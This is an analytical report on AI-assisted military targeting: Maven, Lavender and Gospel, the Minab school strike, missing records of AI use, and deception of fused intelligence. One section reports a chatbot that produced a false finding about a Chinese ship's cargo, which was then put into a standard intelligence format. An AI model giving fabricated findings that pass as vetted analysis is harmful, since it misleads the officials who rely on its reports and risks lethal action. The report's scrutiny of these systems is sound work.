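| What the machine showed | A climbing aircraft with a civilian reply, plus a stray military signal on a separate readout | A missile symbol and no identification reply | Video of a man and a car |
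| What people believed | An F-14 was diving to attack | A missile was homing in on their radar | A bomber was preparing an attack |
| Which check failed | The air-warfare officer did not look at the altitude | The identification signals, and the crew's review of the label | The search for an innocent explanation |
| How long they had | 3 minutes 40 seconds after the captain learned of the aircraft | About 1 minute | About 8 hours of surveillance |

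Investigators need good records to follow an error from its source through each check that should have caught it, because witnesses are unreliable. When Dotterway compared the altitudes that the Vincennes crew remembered with the recorded ones, the differences tended to grow as the airliner approached, to as much as 7,000 feet. In his first public account, Crowe said the plane was diving, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Without the tapes, that might have remained the official version. In Kabul, the Pentagon at first said the strike had stopped an attack, and admitted its mistake only after journalists had traced the driver.

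Accident reports cannot show how often such errors happen. The US Army Research Laboratory put friendly-fire incidents at 18 percent of Patriot engagements in the 2003 war. Two incidents at that rate imply about eleven engagements. The share is alarming, but it doesn't measure the chance that Patriot would fire on a passing friendly aircraft, because it leaves out the aircraft that flew safely past the 54 deployed batteries. Crootof cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents that attributed half of civilian harm cases in Afghanistan to misidentification. That finding identifies a leading cause of harm, but not the proportion of all strikes that hit the wrong people.

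The cause identified can also depend on who is investigating. Fogarty emphasized stress aboard Vincennes, Dotterway the failure to tell two aircraft apart, and Crootof automation bias. *Machine Failing* (2024) uses Vincennes and Patriot to support a theory about how the military buys and develops software. Each account suggests a different remedy, and there is no way to test which would have worked.

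Hindsight makes the right evidence look more obvious than it was. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the region had challenged 150 aircraft or vessels by radio. Of these, 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only two were airliners, so Rogers had some reason to expect a fighter. But the timetable listed ten civilian flights from Bandar Abbas that day, and a reader who knows what happened will give that figure more weight. Said found that a child was visible in the Kabul video two minutes before the launch, but added that viewers would notice only if they were looking for the child.

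Investigators also usually examine one kind of error at a time, so commanders who apply their lessons can make the opposite error. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft mistakenly attacked the American frigate Stark. The United States then revised its rules to stress that captains did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. Fogarty listed the Stark attack among the reasons for Rogers's decision to fire on Flight 655.

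## How AI targeting systems have been used in Gaza and Iran

Outsiders have had to rely mostly on statements from officials, vendors and anonymous soldiers to assess the software that proposed targets in Gaza and Iran. These statements describe fairly well what the systems do and how fast they work, but include little information about how often the systems are wrong. The investigators of the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns, by contrast, could question the crews and study official records.

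### What the Maven Smart System does

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to have computers search drone video, because cameras were recording far more than analysts could watch. The Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds, grew out of that project. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes the system, relying partly on unpublished Palantir documents. US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to the journalist Katrina Manson, and people in the industry told CSIS that the number has since risen significantly. The data sources include satellite and drone imagery, radar, intercepted communications and documents.

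Image-recognition programs draw a yellow box around anything that might be a target. A user can select a box and compare the aircraft and other weapons within reach by distance, fuel and time to strike. The system recommends and ranks these options, and the user can order the strike and watch the result on the same screen. Klare adds that after an attack the system can review damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes. If those reports record only that a building was destroyed, the new list will carry forward any mistake about what the building was.

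The military added Anthropic's Claude to Maven in late 2024, and accounts of its role differ. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes it as scanning and summarizing documents. In a podcast interview, Bateman and Manson's *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (2026), Manson said that language models speed up the steps that lead to a decision but do not find targets in imagery. Klare describes a larger role for the combined system, saying that commanders use it to generate lists of targets by type and rank them by importance. A ranked list shapes a commander's choice much more directly than a summary does, though a summary can also mislead if it leaves out a reason for doubt.

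The AI model behind a commander's map can also be replaced without changing how the map looks. The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026) reported that American forces used Anthropic's tools to attack Iran within hours of the president's order to stop using them. The Pentagon has since recruited OpenAI and others to take over Anthropic's role, according to Klare. A commander who had learned where Claude's summaries tended to go wrong would have to learn the replacement's weaknesses from scratch.

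The software passes strike requests up the chain of command for people to approve, and officers are supposed to review every target. Albergotti's sources, who include former officials and unnamed people familiar with the campaign, say fixed sites usually come from a list that Central Command has built up over decades, which military lawyers examine and human reviewers check again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. They say AI mostly helps to find unknown or moving targets. But Air Force Times cites a Washington Post report that the software generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours of the war. Both accounts could be true if the software was calculating coordinates for sites that people had already chosen.

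### Staffing and speed

The most quoted claim about Maven, that 20 people can now do the work of 2,000, comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the system. In exercises, the corps used Maven to match the performance of the American cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps had about 20 people in its cell, compared with more than 2,000 in the earlier one. The general in charge judged progress by the efficiency of targeting, and Probasco gives no error rate for either cell.

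Later versions of this claim are stronger. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) quotes the then head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency as saying that the 20 people had outperformed the older cell. Airwars also reports that Maven can already achieve 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, which Probasco described as a goal of army leaders. If 20 people made 1,000 decisions in an hour, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time.

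Maven could in principle allow more careful review. Drew Cukor, who founded Project Maven, recalled that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. A command could use the time Maven saves to spend longer on each target, handle more targets or cut staff. The comparison with 2003 measures success only by the cut in staff.

In Iran, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and, by a White House count, more than 13,000 in the first 38 days. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives the 13,000 figure for the one-month mark. Manson put the total at roughly 6,000 after ten days, so the pace fell from 1,000 on the first day to about 250 a day over the last four weeks. Forces that begin with a prepared list would probably start fast. The first day's total therefore doesn't show how many targets the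 software found, and dividing 24 hours by 1,000 would not show how long anyone spent reviewing each target.

### How accurate Maven is

The usual accuracy figures for Maven come from a 2024 Bloomberg report. In tests, the system identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for analysts from the 18th Airborne Corps. Airwars writes that snow, dense foliage and decoys hinder it, and that its accuracy can drop below 30 percent in desert like that of western Iraq. Other accounts say that its training images came mostly from deserts and that it did worse elsewhere, so it is unclear which conditions it handles worst.

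These figures are too old to describe the current system, because developers revise the programs often. Soldiers told Probasco's team that they had noticed one program performing worse as the weather changed and had worked with the developers to improve it. CSIS writes that Maven has improved dramatically since the exercises of 2023 and 2024 but gives no error rate. In March 2026 Manson was still calling for public examples of where an algorithm is and isn't reliable.

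It is also unclear what the 60 percent measured. If it means the program found 60 of every 100 tanks, it does not count the other objects the program labelled as tanks. For every 60 tanks found, five false alarms would mean that 92 percent of the tank labels were correct, while 60 false alarms would mean that only half were.

How much a program like this helps depends on how analysts use it. Suppose that analysts working alone would find 84 of 100 tanks and the program would find 60. If the analysts also search the whole image themselves, and their misses are independent of the program's, together they will find about 94. If they look only where the program has drawn a box, they will find at most 60, and the other 40 become errors of omission. Without the program, though, nobody would look at most of these images. An executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst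 would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery.

None of this measures how accurately Maven identifies what a building is used for. A program may recognize lorries perfectly and still be unable to detect whether they carry rockets or flour.

### Gospel and Lavender

Israel's military has used a system called the Gospel to propose targets, mainly buildings, and another called Lavender to identify people with apparent links to Hamas. Airwars reports that Lavender at one stage identified 37,000 potential targets. One Israeli intelligence source described spending 20 seconds on each target and having "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Reviewing all 37,000 at that rate would take about 206 hours.

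Yuval Abraham first published these claims in +972 Magazine in April 2024, based on interviews with six unnamed intelligence officers. They told him that reviewers often checked only that the target was a man. They also said the army approved wide use of Lavender about two weeks into the war, after staff checked several hundred of its selections by hand and judged that about 90 percent were correctly linked to Hamas. The 10 percent error rate that critics quote comes from this check.

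The military denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. Lawyers who have described Israeli procedure write that legal advisers, engineers and senior intelligence officers revise proposals in a target room before a commander decides. In December 2024, however, the Washington Post reported that early in the war the military had loosened its requirements for verifying Lavender's output. The Post cited unnamed people, as Abraham had. Its report supports his account, but the two may not be fully independent, because readers cannot tell whether they had separate sources.

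The accounts may conflict less than they appear to. A rule requiring independent examination does not prevent an officer from finishing it in 20 seconds. A target room might also handle buildings and senior commanders while the names of junior fighters go through a quicker process. Records of how long reviewers took and how many names they rejected would help settle the matter, but the military has not released them.

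If the 10 percent figure is right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people had no proper link to Hamas. An estimate from a sample of 300 names would range from about 2,400 to 5,000. The true rate of mistaken targets could well be higher, because Hamas also ran Gaza's civil government, so people linked to Hamas were not necessarily fighters. The staff who checked the sample presumably used the army's files, so they would have missed any errors in them. The rate would also rise if the army lowered the score needed to list someone, as it might to get more names.

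Abraham's sources knew that Lavender made mistakes but followed it because the army had approved its use. They relied on the system without trusting it much, which does not fit the usual picture of automation bias, and the fault lies mainly with the policy. The experiments in which Israeli personnel were more reluctant to approve strikes based on software are compatible with this account, since those participants were free to refuse.

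### A false report about a Chinese ship

American forces nearly acted on a chatbot's mistake in the spring of 2026. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported for CNN, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, that an intelligence report circulated during the Iran war said a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. According to The Indian Express' summary of the CNN story, *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, an analyst at Special Operations Command had given a chatbot details of the ship's manifest, intercepts and open-source material, and the chatbot misidentified the cargo. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the report more closely and found the error.

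The story relies on four unnamed sources. CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product, or what the ship was actually carrying. A defence official declined to discuss the case with the Daily Beast but said the department was committed to "rigorous verification of all intelligence inputs" (*Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*).

The analyst had used AI again to put the finding into the standard format of an intelligence report. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* points out that military decision-makers are used to treating such documents as reliable. The format normally means that trained people have weighed the evidence, but this report contained a chatbot's guess. One of CNN's sources said that similar fabrications had turned up elsewhere in the intelligence agencies, which have no single standard for verifying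 what AI tools produce.

A late check caught the error in this case, probably because boarding a Chinese ship is rare and dangerous and everyone was focused on one report. A wrong entry among 1,000 targets in a day would be less likely to get a second look. A boarding party would also have found the error when it inspected the cargo, though perhaps after a confrontation, whereas a missile might have destroyed the evidence.

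### Missing records of AI use

Researchers would need to know which strikes used AI to find out whether it makes targeting errors more or less common. Airwars, which monitors civilian harm in war, found that the US military could not say whether AI had been used even in a strike that it acknowledged had killed a civilian. In February 2024, American aircraft attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that image-recognition software had helped to identify targets. The military later accepted that the attacks had killed one civilian, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student.

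When Airwars asked whether AI had contributed to the death, a military spokesperson first said there was no indication of AI at any point in the targeting. The spokesperson then said there was "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those Moore had described. The first answer therefore meant only that investigators had seen no sign of AI, and they may not have looked for any. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm and found none that examined the technology used to choose the target.

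As a hypothetical example, suppose that 100 of the 13,000 strikes in Iran hit the wrong target and that AI helped select 60 of those 100.

| Strikes that used AI | Error rate with AI | Error rate without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 of 13,000 | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| 4,000 of 13,000 | 1.5% | 0.4% |

The same 100 errors would make AI look twice as safe as the older methods or more than three times as dangerous, depending on how many of the successful strikes used it. Even with a more careful count of the errors, the military could not compare AI with the older methods unless it recorded AI use for every strike, including those that nobody complains about.

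Records would also need to show how AI was used, not just whether it was. Software might have spotted the target, summarized its file or only picked the aircraft, and an error in each role would call for a different remedy. If AI mainly handles moving targets, as Albergotti's sources say, it may have a higher error rate because its targets are harder to identify, so researchers would need to compare targets of the same kind.

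The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency has created a standard notice for AI-generated intelligence products, so some labelling is possible. To be useful for this purpose, the notice would have to stay with the information through to the strike record. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that no one checks the answer afterwards, and that this matters more than whether a person or a machine made the decision.

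### Whether the number of targets is the larger danger

Shereshevsky thinks the debate about deference misses a more serious problem. With Yuval Shany of the Hebrew University, he argues that the law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them. Armies have left many such targets alone, partly for moral or practical reasons and partly because they could not find or strike them all. In Shereshevsky's example, a human process identifies 100 lawful targets a year, while an AI system generates 50 a day. An army using the AI system could cause far more destruction without breaking any rule, even if every officer's trust in the software were perfectly calibrated. He presents this as a theoretical argument.

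The Iran war gives this argument some support. Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, told O'Connor that the systems are used mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported that by July 2026 the head of Central Command had told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted. If so, a lack of capacity was no longer limiting the strikes.

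But O'Connor notes that General Curtis LeMay made similar remarks during the Korean War and Donald Rumsfeld during the war in Afghanistan, long before Maven, so armies can evidently run out of targets without AI. The shortage in Iran also suggests that software cannot produce lawful targets without limit, at least against a state with a finite number of bases and launchers. Shereshevsky himself leaves open whether armies in bitter urban wars would destroy much less without such systems. Researchers would have to compare similar campaigns with and without them to find out, which the missing records make difficult.

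Volume and error are also harder to separate than the argument implies. If 2 percent of targets are wrong, 100 targets a year include two mistakes, while 50 targets a day include 365 mistakes a year, and reviewers having less time for each target could add more. Whether volume or error is the larger danger depends on the error rate. The figures below are illustrative and use an assumed average of one civilian killed per lawful strike and ten per wrongful strike.

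| Share of strikes that are wrongful | Civilians killed in lawful strikes, per 100 strikes | Civilians killed in wrongful strikes, per 100 strikes |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98 | 20 |
| 10% | 90 | 100 |

Shereshevsky and Shany are right that lawful strikes do most of the harm if the error rate is 2 percent, but at 10 percent mistakes do slightly more. Better checking would reduce only the deaths from mistakes (last column). Halving the number of strikes would halve the deaths from both mistakes and lawful strikes, unless the targets left standing went on to kill people.

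## The strike on the school in Minab, February 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, American cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The school stood next to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), on land that was once part of the base, and American records still classified the building as an IRGC facility. The building's record went into the Maven Smart System along with other possible targets, and the system recommended the site as a target for the first day.

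The public knows more about this strike than about any other targeting error by a command that was using AI to fuse its intelligence. But the Pentagon had not published its investigation by early December 2026, so nearly everything publicly known about the decisions comes from anonymous sources. The fullest account is Bloomberg's, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which draws on officials directly involved in the inquiry. CNN published another in July, summarized in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The two accounts overlap but disagree on a point that matters for the study of trust.

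### The missiles and the dead

There is evidence independent of leaks that American forces hit the school. Munitions experts thought the fragments were consistent with Tomahawk missiles, and the United States is the only country in the war known to operate them, according to the law and policy site Just Security. Video shows a Tomahawk striking the neighbouring base on the same day. On 4 March the Pentagon showed reporters a map of its strikes with a mark at Minab's location, according to Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

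The missiles do not seem to have gone astray, either; someone had supplied accurate coordinates for the wrong building. Amnesty International found that guided weapons hit the school directly, along with 12 structures inside the base. A UN fact-finding mission of independent experts concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

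The school was closing when the missiles hit. According to Airwars (2026), many bereaved parents said they had half an hour or less between the first notice and the strike. Most differences between casualty counts come from early figures that officials later corrected.

| Who gives the figure | Total dead | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Airwars, from victims it identified by name | At least 157 | 123 |
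| The prosecutor of Minab County, April | 156 | 120 pupils |
| Iranian state media, earlier | 168 | Most |
| Iranian authorities, to the New York Times in March | At least 175 | Not given |
| Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, early March | Not given | 150 pupils |

The figure of 175 comes from Human Rights Watch (2026), which cites the New York Times. *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*, by Stewart and Ali, is the source for the ambassador's figure. Some outlets, including The New Arab, give 168 as the number of children killed, but the prosecutor used 168 as the total death toll in his statement, which reduced it to 156. His count includes 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old fetus.

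In March a journalist interviewed in Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) doubted the Iranian figures and asked what 65 boys would have been doing in a girls' school. But the school taught boys on the ground floor and girls upstairs. Airwars' total was also nearly the same as the prosecutor's, though Airwars used his list of names as one of its starting points.

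### How the record stayed wrong

The building had been a school for about ten years.

| Date | What happened | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | The building is still part of the military compound | Satellite images |
| 2016 | The school is operating, and a fence divides it from the base | UN mission; satellite images |
| 2017 | Walls and separate entrances are complete | Satellite images |
| 2018 | Painted walls, a football pitch and play markings are visible from above | Satellite image |
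| 2019 | An analyst notices changes and logs them in a tool with no link to the target database | Unnamed sources, to Bloomberg |
| Later | Staff review the building several times, and nobody corrects the record | Bloomberg's reporting in June |
| Before the war | Senior officials receive warnings that the target data are old, and go ahead | Three unnamed sources, to CNN |
| 28 February 2026 | Missiles hit the school | Video, fragments, satellite images |

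Old intelligence doesn't fully explain the error, though it usually gets the blame. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a New York Times report that the imagery was seven years old. That would date it to early 2019, when the walls had been up for about two years and the playground markings had been visible since at least 2018. If the figure is right, the image should have shown a school, or at least a site cut off from the base.

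The building's label was probably older than the 2019 image. CNN's account implies that the compound was added to the database well over ten years ago, when the building was still part of it. A reviewer who opened the image to check that the building was still standing would have seen that it was. To catch the mistake, the reviewer had to ask what the building was used for, and the file already listed it as an IRGC building. This is a guess about what the reviewers did, but it would explain how several reviews could leave the record unchanged. Kaine (2026), a US senator, wrote to the defence secretary in July that the school had been repeatedly "revalidated" as a legitimate target.

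The school would have been easy to identify for anyone who looked it up. Reuters reported that it had a website and years of online activity. The UN mission listed signs, playgrounds and murals on the outside walls, as quoted in The Times of Israel's *UN mission*. The mission also cited public reports that earlier satellite images showed children gathered in the courtyard.

The database made corrections difficult. According to The Decoder, it dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual updates. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it, and its automated replacement is years late. Commands were working from stale records well before Maven became central to their planning. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data were 10 or 20 years old.

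### The last days before the war

The officials who spoke to Bloomberg described small failures and missed chances that added up, with no single catastrophic decision. The administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack, which left less time to finalize targets. IRGC naval sites were high on Central Command's list because planners wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond.

In past wars, staff spent hours preparing lists of proposed targets. Before this war, Maven condensed much of that work into several minutes, the officials said. The work included assessing how each target fitted the operation's aims, which is different from finding out what a building is used for. So the officials' figure does not show how long anyone spent on the evidence about Minab, and nobody has published that time.

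US forces may have skipped several checks that might have exposed the error. No specialist in preventing civilian harm reviewed the site, partly because of staffing cuts and commanders' decision not to involve those specialists in planning. Such reviews were routine but not compulsory, and Bloomberg notes that one might not have raised doubts about the school. Two Israeli officials told The Washington Post (2026) that the Americans had not cross-checked this target with Israel's military.

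It is also unclear whether Central Command asked the intelligence agencies to vet the target, a step that American doctrine leaves optional. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping it for the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. If vetting did take place, it failed to stop the strike, which might be more worrying, because a commander who skips vetting at least knows that the target hasn't been vetted.

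CNN's three sources also said that the Pentagon's target-development platform had repeatedly shown alerts that old intelligence needed to be verified again. They said senior officials ignored the alerts for the sake of "expediency", and that this contributed directly to the strike. According to Common Dreams, which quotes the CNN report, the alerts warned that intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted".

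### Why the missing warning mattered

Officials told Bloomberg that some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence on possible targets. The officials thought these staff relied too much on its AI. If the officials are right, the staff made an error of omission.

A hypothetical officer with this belief who opened the Minab entry would see an IRGC naval facility and no warning about the age of the record. The officer would assume that Maven flags records that are out of date or contradicted by other intelligence, and would take the absence of a flag to mean that this record had passed a check. With hundreds of other targets waiting, opening recent imagery or searching for the site online would seem like repeating that check, so the officer would move on without seeing the playground.

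Acting on the wrong label was also an error of commission. The two errors call for different training, because an officer can be properly sceptical of what Maven recommends and still be wrong about what it checks.

A hypothetical calculation shows how much that belief could matter. Suppose that 3 percent of sites change use each year, so a ten-year-old record has a 74 percent chance of still being right. Suppose also that a working checker would flag 90 percent of stale records and wrongly flag 5 percent of sound ones. If the software had this checker and raised no flag, the chance that the record was right would rise to 96 percent. If the software had no checker, the chance would stay at 74 percent. If a strike required 95 percent confidence, an officer who wrongly believed the checker existed would approve the target, while one who knew there was none would ask for a new look at the site.

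Lee and See would call this poor specificity, because the staff trusted Maven to perform a function it apparently did not have. This mistake is harder to unlearn than the one Skitka's students made, since their aid usually did prompt them and they could in principle have noticed when it didn't. Staff who expect a warning that the software never gives can believe for months that all their records are sound.

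This explanation calls for caution. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg did not know why the staff expected Maven to do this, and the published account does not give the number of people involved or establish that any of them handled the Minab file. People who have made a terrible mistake also have a reason to tell investigators they thought the computer was checking. Some of the staff may have had no time to look, in which case they would have missed the school with or without Maven.

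CNN's account is harder to reconcile with an omission error. If the software displayed alerts about old intelligence, anyone who saw them and carried on was overriding a warning rather than missing a problem because no warning appeared. The two accounts could describe different people, with senior officials seeing the alerts and more junior staff seeing a target that had already passed review. They could also describe different software, because the target-development platform in CNN's account may not have been Maven.

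The content of the alerts also matters. A message that much of the target list is old applies to hundreds of sites and gives officials no reason to check Minab first. They could have dismissed it as something they already knew. An alert that the Minab building had gained its own wall and entrance would have been much harder to dismiss.

### What the 2019 note could have changed

The analyst's note might have supplied that specific alert. American standards rely on somebody noticing a change of use to prompt a new vetting. In 2019 an analyst apparently noticed physical changes that could have been the first sign of a change of use, but the note went into a tool that was not connected to the target database, so it could not reach the vetting procedure.

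On the same invented figures, the ten-year-old record gives odds of 2.8 to 1 that the building is still military. Suppose an analyst is ten times as likely to note such changes at a site that has changed use as at one that hasn't. The note would then cut the odds to 0.28 to 1, a probability of 22 percent. If it were only twice as likely, the probability would still be just 58 percent. Both figures are far below a 95 percent threshold for a strike.

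A connection alone would not have guaranteed this. The Decoder's headline describes the note as "saying one was a school", but its article reports only that the analyst flagged changes, and Bloomberg likewise mentions remarks about modifications. If the analyst wrote "new perimeter wall", a later reader might have concluded that the IRGC was improving its security. A program would also need a way to mark a label as doubtful based on a free-text remark, or at least to show the remark to a reviewer. And if officials did dismiss the warnings that CNN describes, they might have dismissed this one too.

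Still, a connected note would have given reviewers a stated reason to doubt a record that otherwise appeared settled. They would have had a named site, a date and a colleague's observation to check, and recent imagery could have quickly shown whether the colleague was right. CNN's reporting partly supports the story of the lost note, since one source said that a separate surveillance tool had picked up the changes but that the findings never reached the database.

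### The dispute over the cause

The first sources to discuss AI's role mostly did not blame it. Albergotti blamed humans in a March article, and Just Security reported that officials thought AI was unlikely to be the cause. These sources were probably right about where the error began, because the label went into the database years before Maven became central to American planning, and the building could end up on the list without any program misreading an image.

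But the officials Bloomberg cited were talking about a later stage, when people could still have caught the error. People's reliance on AI could have helped a false record survive even if AI had no part in creating it. Headlines that frame the question as whether humans or AI killed the children exclude this possibility.

Palantir says it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for data quality. They added that users of tools like Maven often come to understand what the tools do differently from how the contract describes it.

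That addresses contractual fault better than it explains what went wrong. If the contract did not require Maven to look for stale records, Maven did not malfunction by failing to find one. But Palantir also has staff at Central Command's headquarters who keep the software running, so it matters whether any of them knew about the mistaken expectation or encouraged it. Since the strike, Palantir has added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, according to a person familiar with the work. The company could evidently build such a check, but nobody has shown that it would have caught this error.

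Others blame the military as an institution. Crootof, a legal scholar, argues that the Pentagon, not AI, is responsible for preventable targeting mistakes. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, told Bloomberg that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He said targeting was a neglected career that had declined so much over two decades of counterterrorism that he could barely find people for the work in 2017.

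The UN mission reached the harshest conclusion, finding in September "reasonable grounds to believe" that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime. It had interviewed 73 people for the whole report, which also covers Iran's repression of protesters, and had studied satellite images, photographs and videos. The mission held that the failure to update the databases and confirm the target "went beyond mere negligence", because the United States had known of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly. The White House denounced the Human Rights Council, which had appointed the mission, and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility.

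A reckless person knowingly takes a serious risk, whereas someone who makes an omission error fails to notice it. An officer who believed that Maven screened out old records would not have been reckless in this sense, but an official who ignored repeated warnings might have been. The mission's finding concerned the United States as a whole, so some people in the chain of command could have been reckless while others made omission errors.

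Some lawyers doubted the mission's reasoning without defending the strike. *The Iran IIFFM’s Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (Opinio Juris, 2026) rejected the mission's war crimes analysis. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thought the mission could have said more to make a convincing case. The mission also had no access to the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry, which would be the best evidence of what anyone in the chain of command knew.

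*UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, attributes to the UN report a finding that the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. If this is correct, it would change the diagnosis, because the error would involve a new report that nobody verified as well as an outdated record. The accounts of the UN report in The Times of Israel, Gulf News and Bloomberg do not mention the finding, so it is a weak basis for any conclusion.

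The outdated record looks like the necessary cause, because a corrected entry would probably have kept the school off the list however much anyone trusted Maven. Misplaced reliance on Maven seems to have contributed, but how much is uncertain. Without the software, staff would have started from the same false label. They might have looked at it more carefully, or they might have been just as rushed.

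### What the full report would settle

Several news organizations have reported that outdated intelligence was the likely cause. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the sources for stories that followed the first report of the preliminary finding, in The New York Times (2026), were mostly describing the same inquiry. The physical evidence separately supports the explanation. The attacking force aimed guided weapons at a building that was formerly inside a base and hit 12 structures still inside it, so it was probably working from an old plan of the base. Amnesty raised the same possibility from its own evidence.

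The claims about trust are less well supported. Only Bloomberg's officials described the belief that Maven would flag stale records, and only CNN's three sources described the ignored alerts. The Pentagon has confirmed neither. In March, Central Command appointed a general from outside the command to investigate, and Bloomberg's officials said in September that the report had been nearly complete for several months. Bloomberg reported that some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible, and one of CNN's sources said officials knew within days how the mistake had happened. But in July, President Trump told Fox News that he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what happened.

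Maven's logs could show how the Minab entry appeared on screen, including the record's date and any alert, and might also show who opened the file and for how long. If an alert appeared and somebody closed it, CNN's version is closer to the truth, and if none appeared, Bloomberg's is. Training materials and messages between Palantir's staff and officers could show where the belief in automatic flags came from.

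In his letter, Kaine asked why the school stayed on the list after an analyst had raised concerns, and what formal procedures existed for reporting and reviewing such concerns. He set a deadline of 14 August. The text of the 2019 note would help answer these questions, as would any request the analyst made to correct the official record. The investigators could also establish what information the later reviewers had, and whether the intelligence agencies vetted the target.

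Even a complete account of the Minab strike would not show how many other records on the target list were wrong. This error came to light because the strike killed more than 120 children in a school that had a website, and other errors may never be discovered. To estimate the error rate, investigators would have to take a random sample of the first day's targets and find out what each had really been. If they checked 100 and found no errors, they could be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 3 percent of the targets were wrong, which could still mean up to 30 errors on a list of 1,000.

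## How adversaries mislead fused intelligence

The record behind the Minab strike was wrong because nobody had corrected it, and no public account suggests that Iran tricked American forces into the strike. But an enemy can also plant false evidence, and fusion makes this kind of deception harder or easier depending on how separate the sources are.

If a deceiver has an even chance of fooling each of three independent sources, the chance of fooling all three is one in eight. If two of the sources copy the first, the deceiver only has to fool that one, and software that doesn't detect the copying will count a single false report as three confirmations. A commander who sees only the fused output can't tell whether the sources agreed independently or copied one another.

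Sources that make honest mistakes independently can still all be wrong at once when an enemy plans what each of them will find. The three warehouse sources are each right 80 percent of the time, and when all three report "military," the building is 98.5 percent likely to be military. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the enemy has staged a civilian building to fool all three. They would then all report "military" for 5.8 percent of civilian buildings instead of 0.8 percent, and the probability that the building is military would fall to 90 percent. That 5 percent risk of deception would rule out a strike that requires a 95 percent probability.

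Deceivers have three main aims, which lead to different mistakes.

| Aim | Mistake the deceiver wants | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Make a false target look real | The enemy wastes weapons or hits the wrong place | Wooden rocket launchers in Ukraine |
| Make a real target look harmless | The enemy holds fire or looks elsewhere | Serbian troops in civilian cars |
| Make commanders distrust a system that works | The enemy ignores correct intelligence | Perhaps fake images of American strikes on dummies |

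### Curveball

Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American intelligence agencies wrongly stated, with high confidence, that Iraq had biological weapons. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of a 2005 report to the US president, traces the error mainly to an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball, who told a foreign intelligence service that Iraq was making biological agents in mobile factories. That service would not let Americans question him but passed its notes to the Defense Intelligence Agency, which issued almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. The office that issued them saw its role as passing information along and did not try to check whether he was telling the truth.

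Three other people seemed to confirm the story about mobile factories, with one report each. One later retracted his statement. American officials declared another a fabricator in May 2002, but nobody withdrew his report, and analysts were using it again by July. The commission found problems with the third as well. The agencies' joint assessment of October 2002 nevertheless attributed the claim about the factories to "multiple sensitive sources".

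The number of reports probably made the case look stronger than it was. A reader who let each of 100 reports raise the odds by 5 percent would multiply the odds by 131. The commission criticized the president's daily intelligence briefing for a similar reason, that a steady run of items on one topic looks like confirmation even if they all come from one source.

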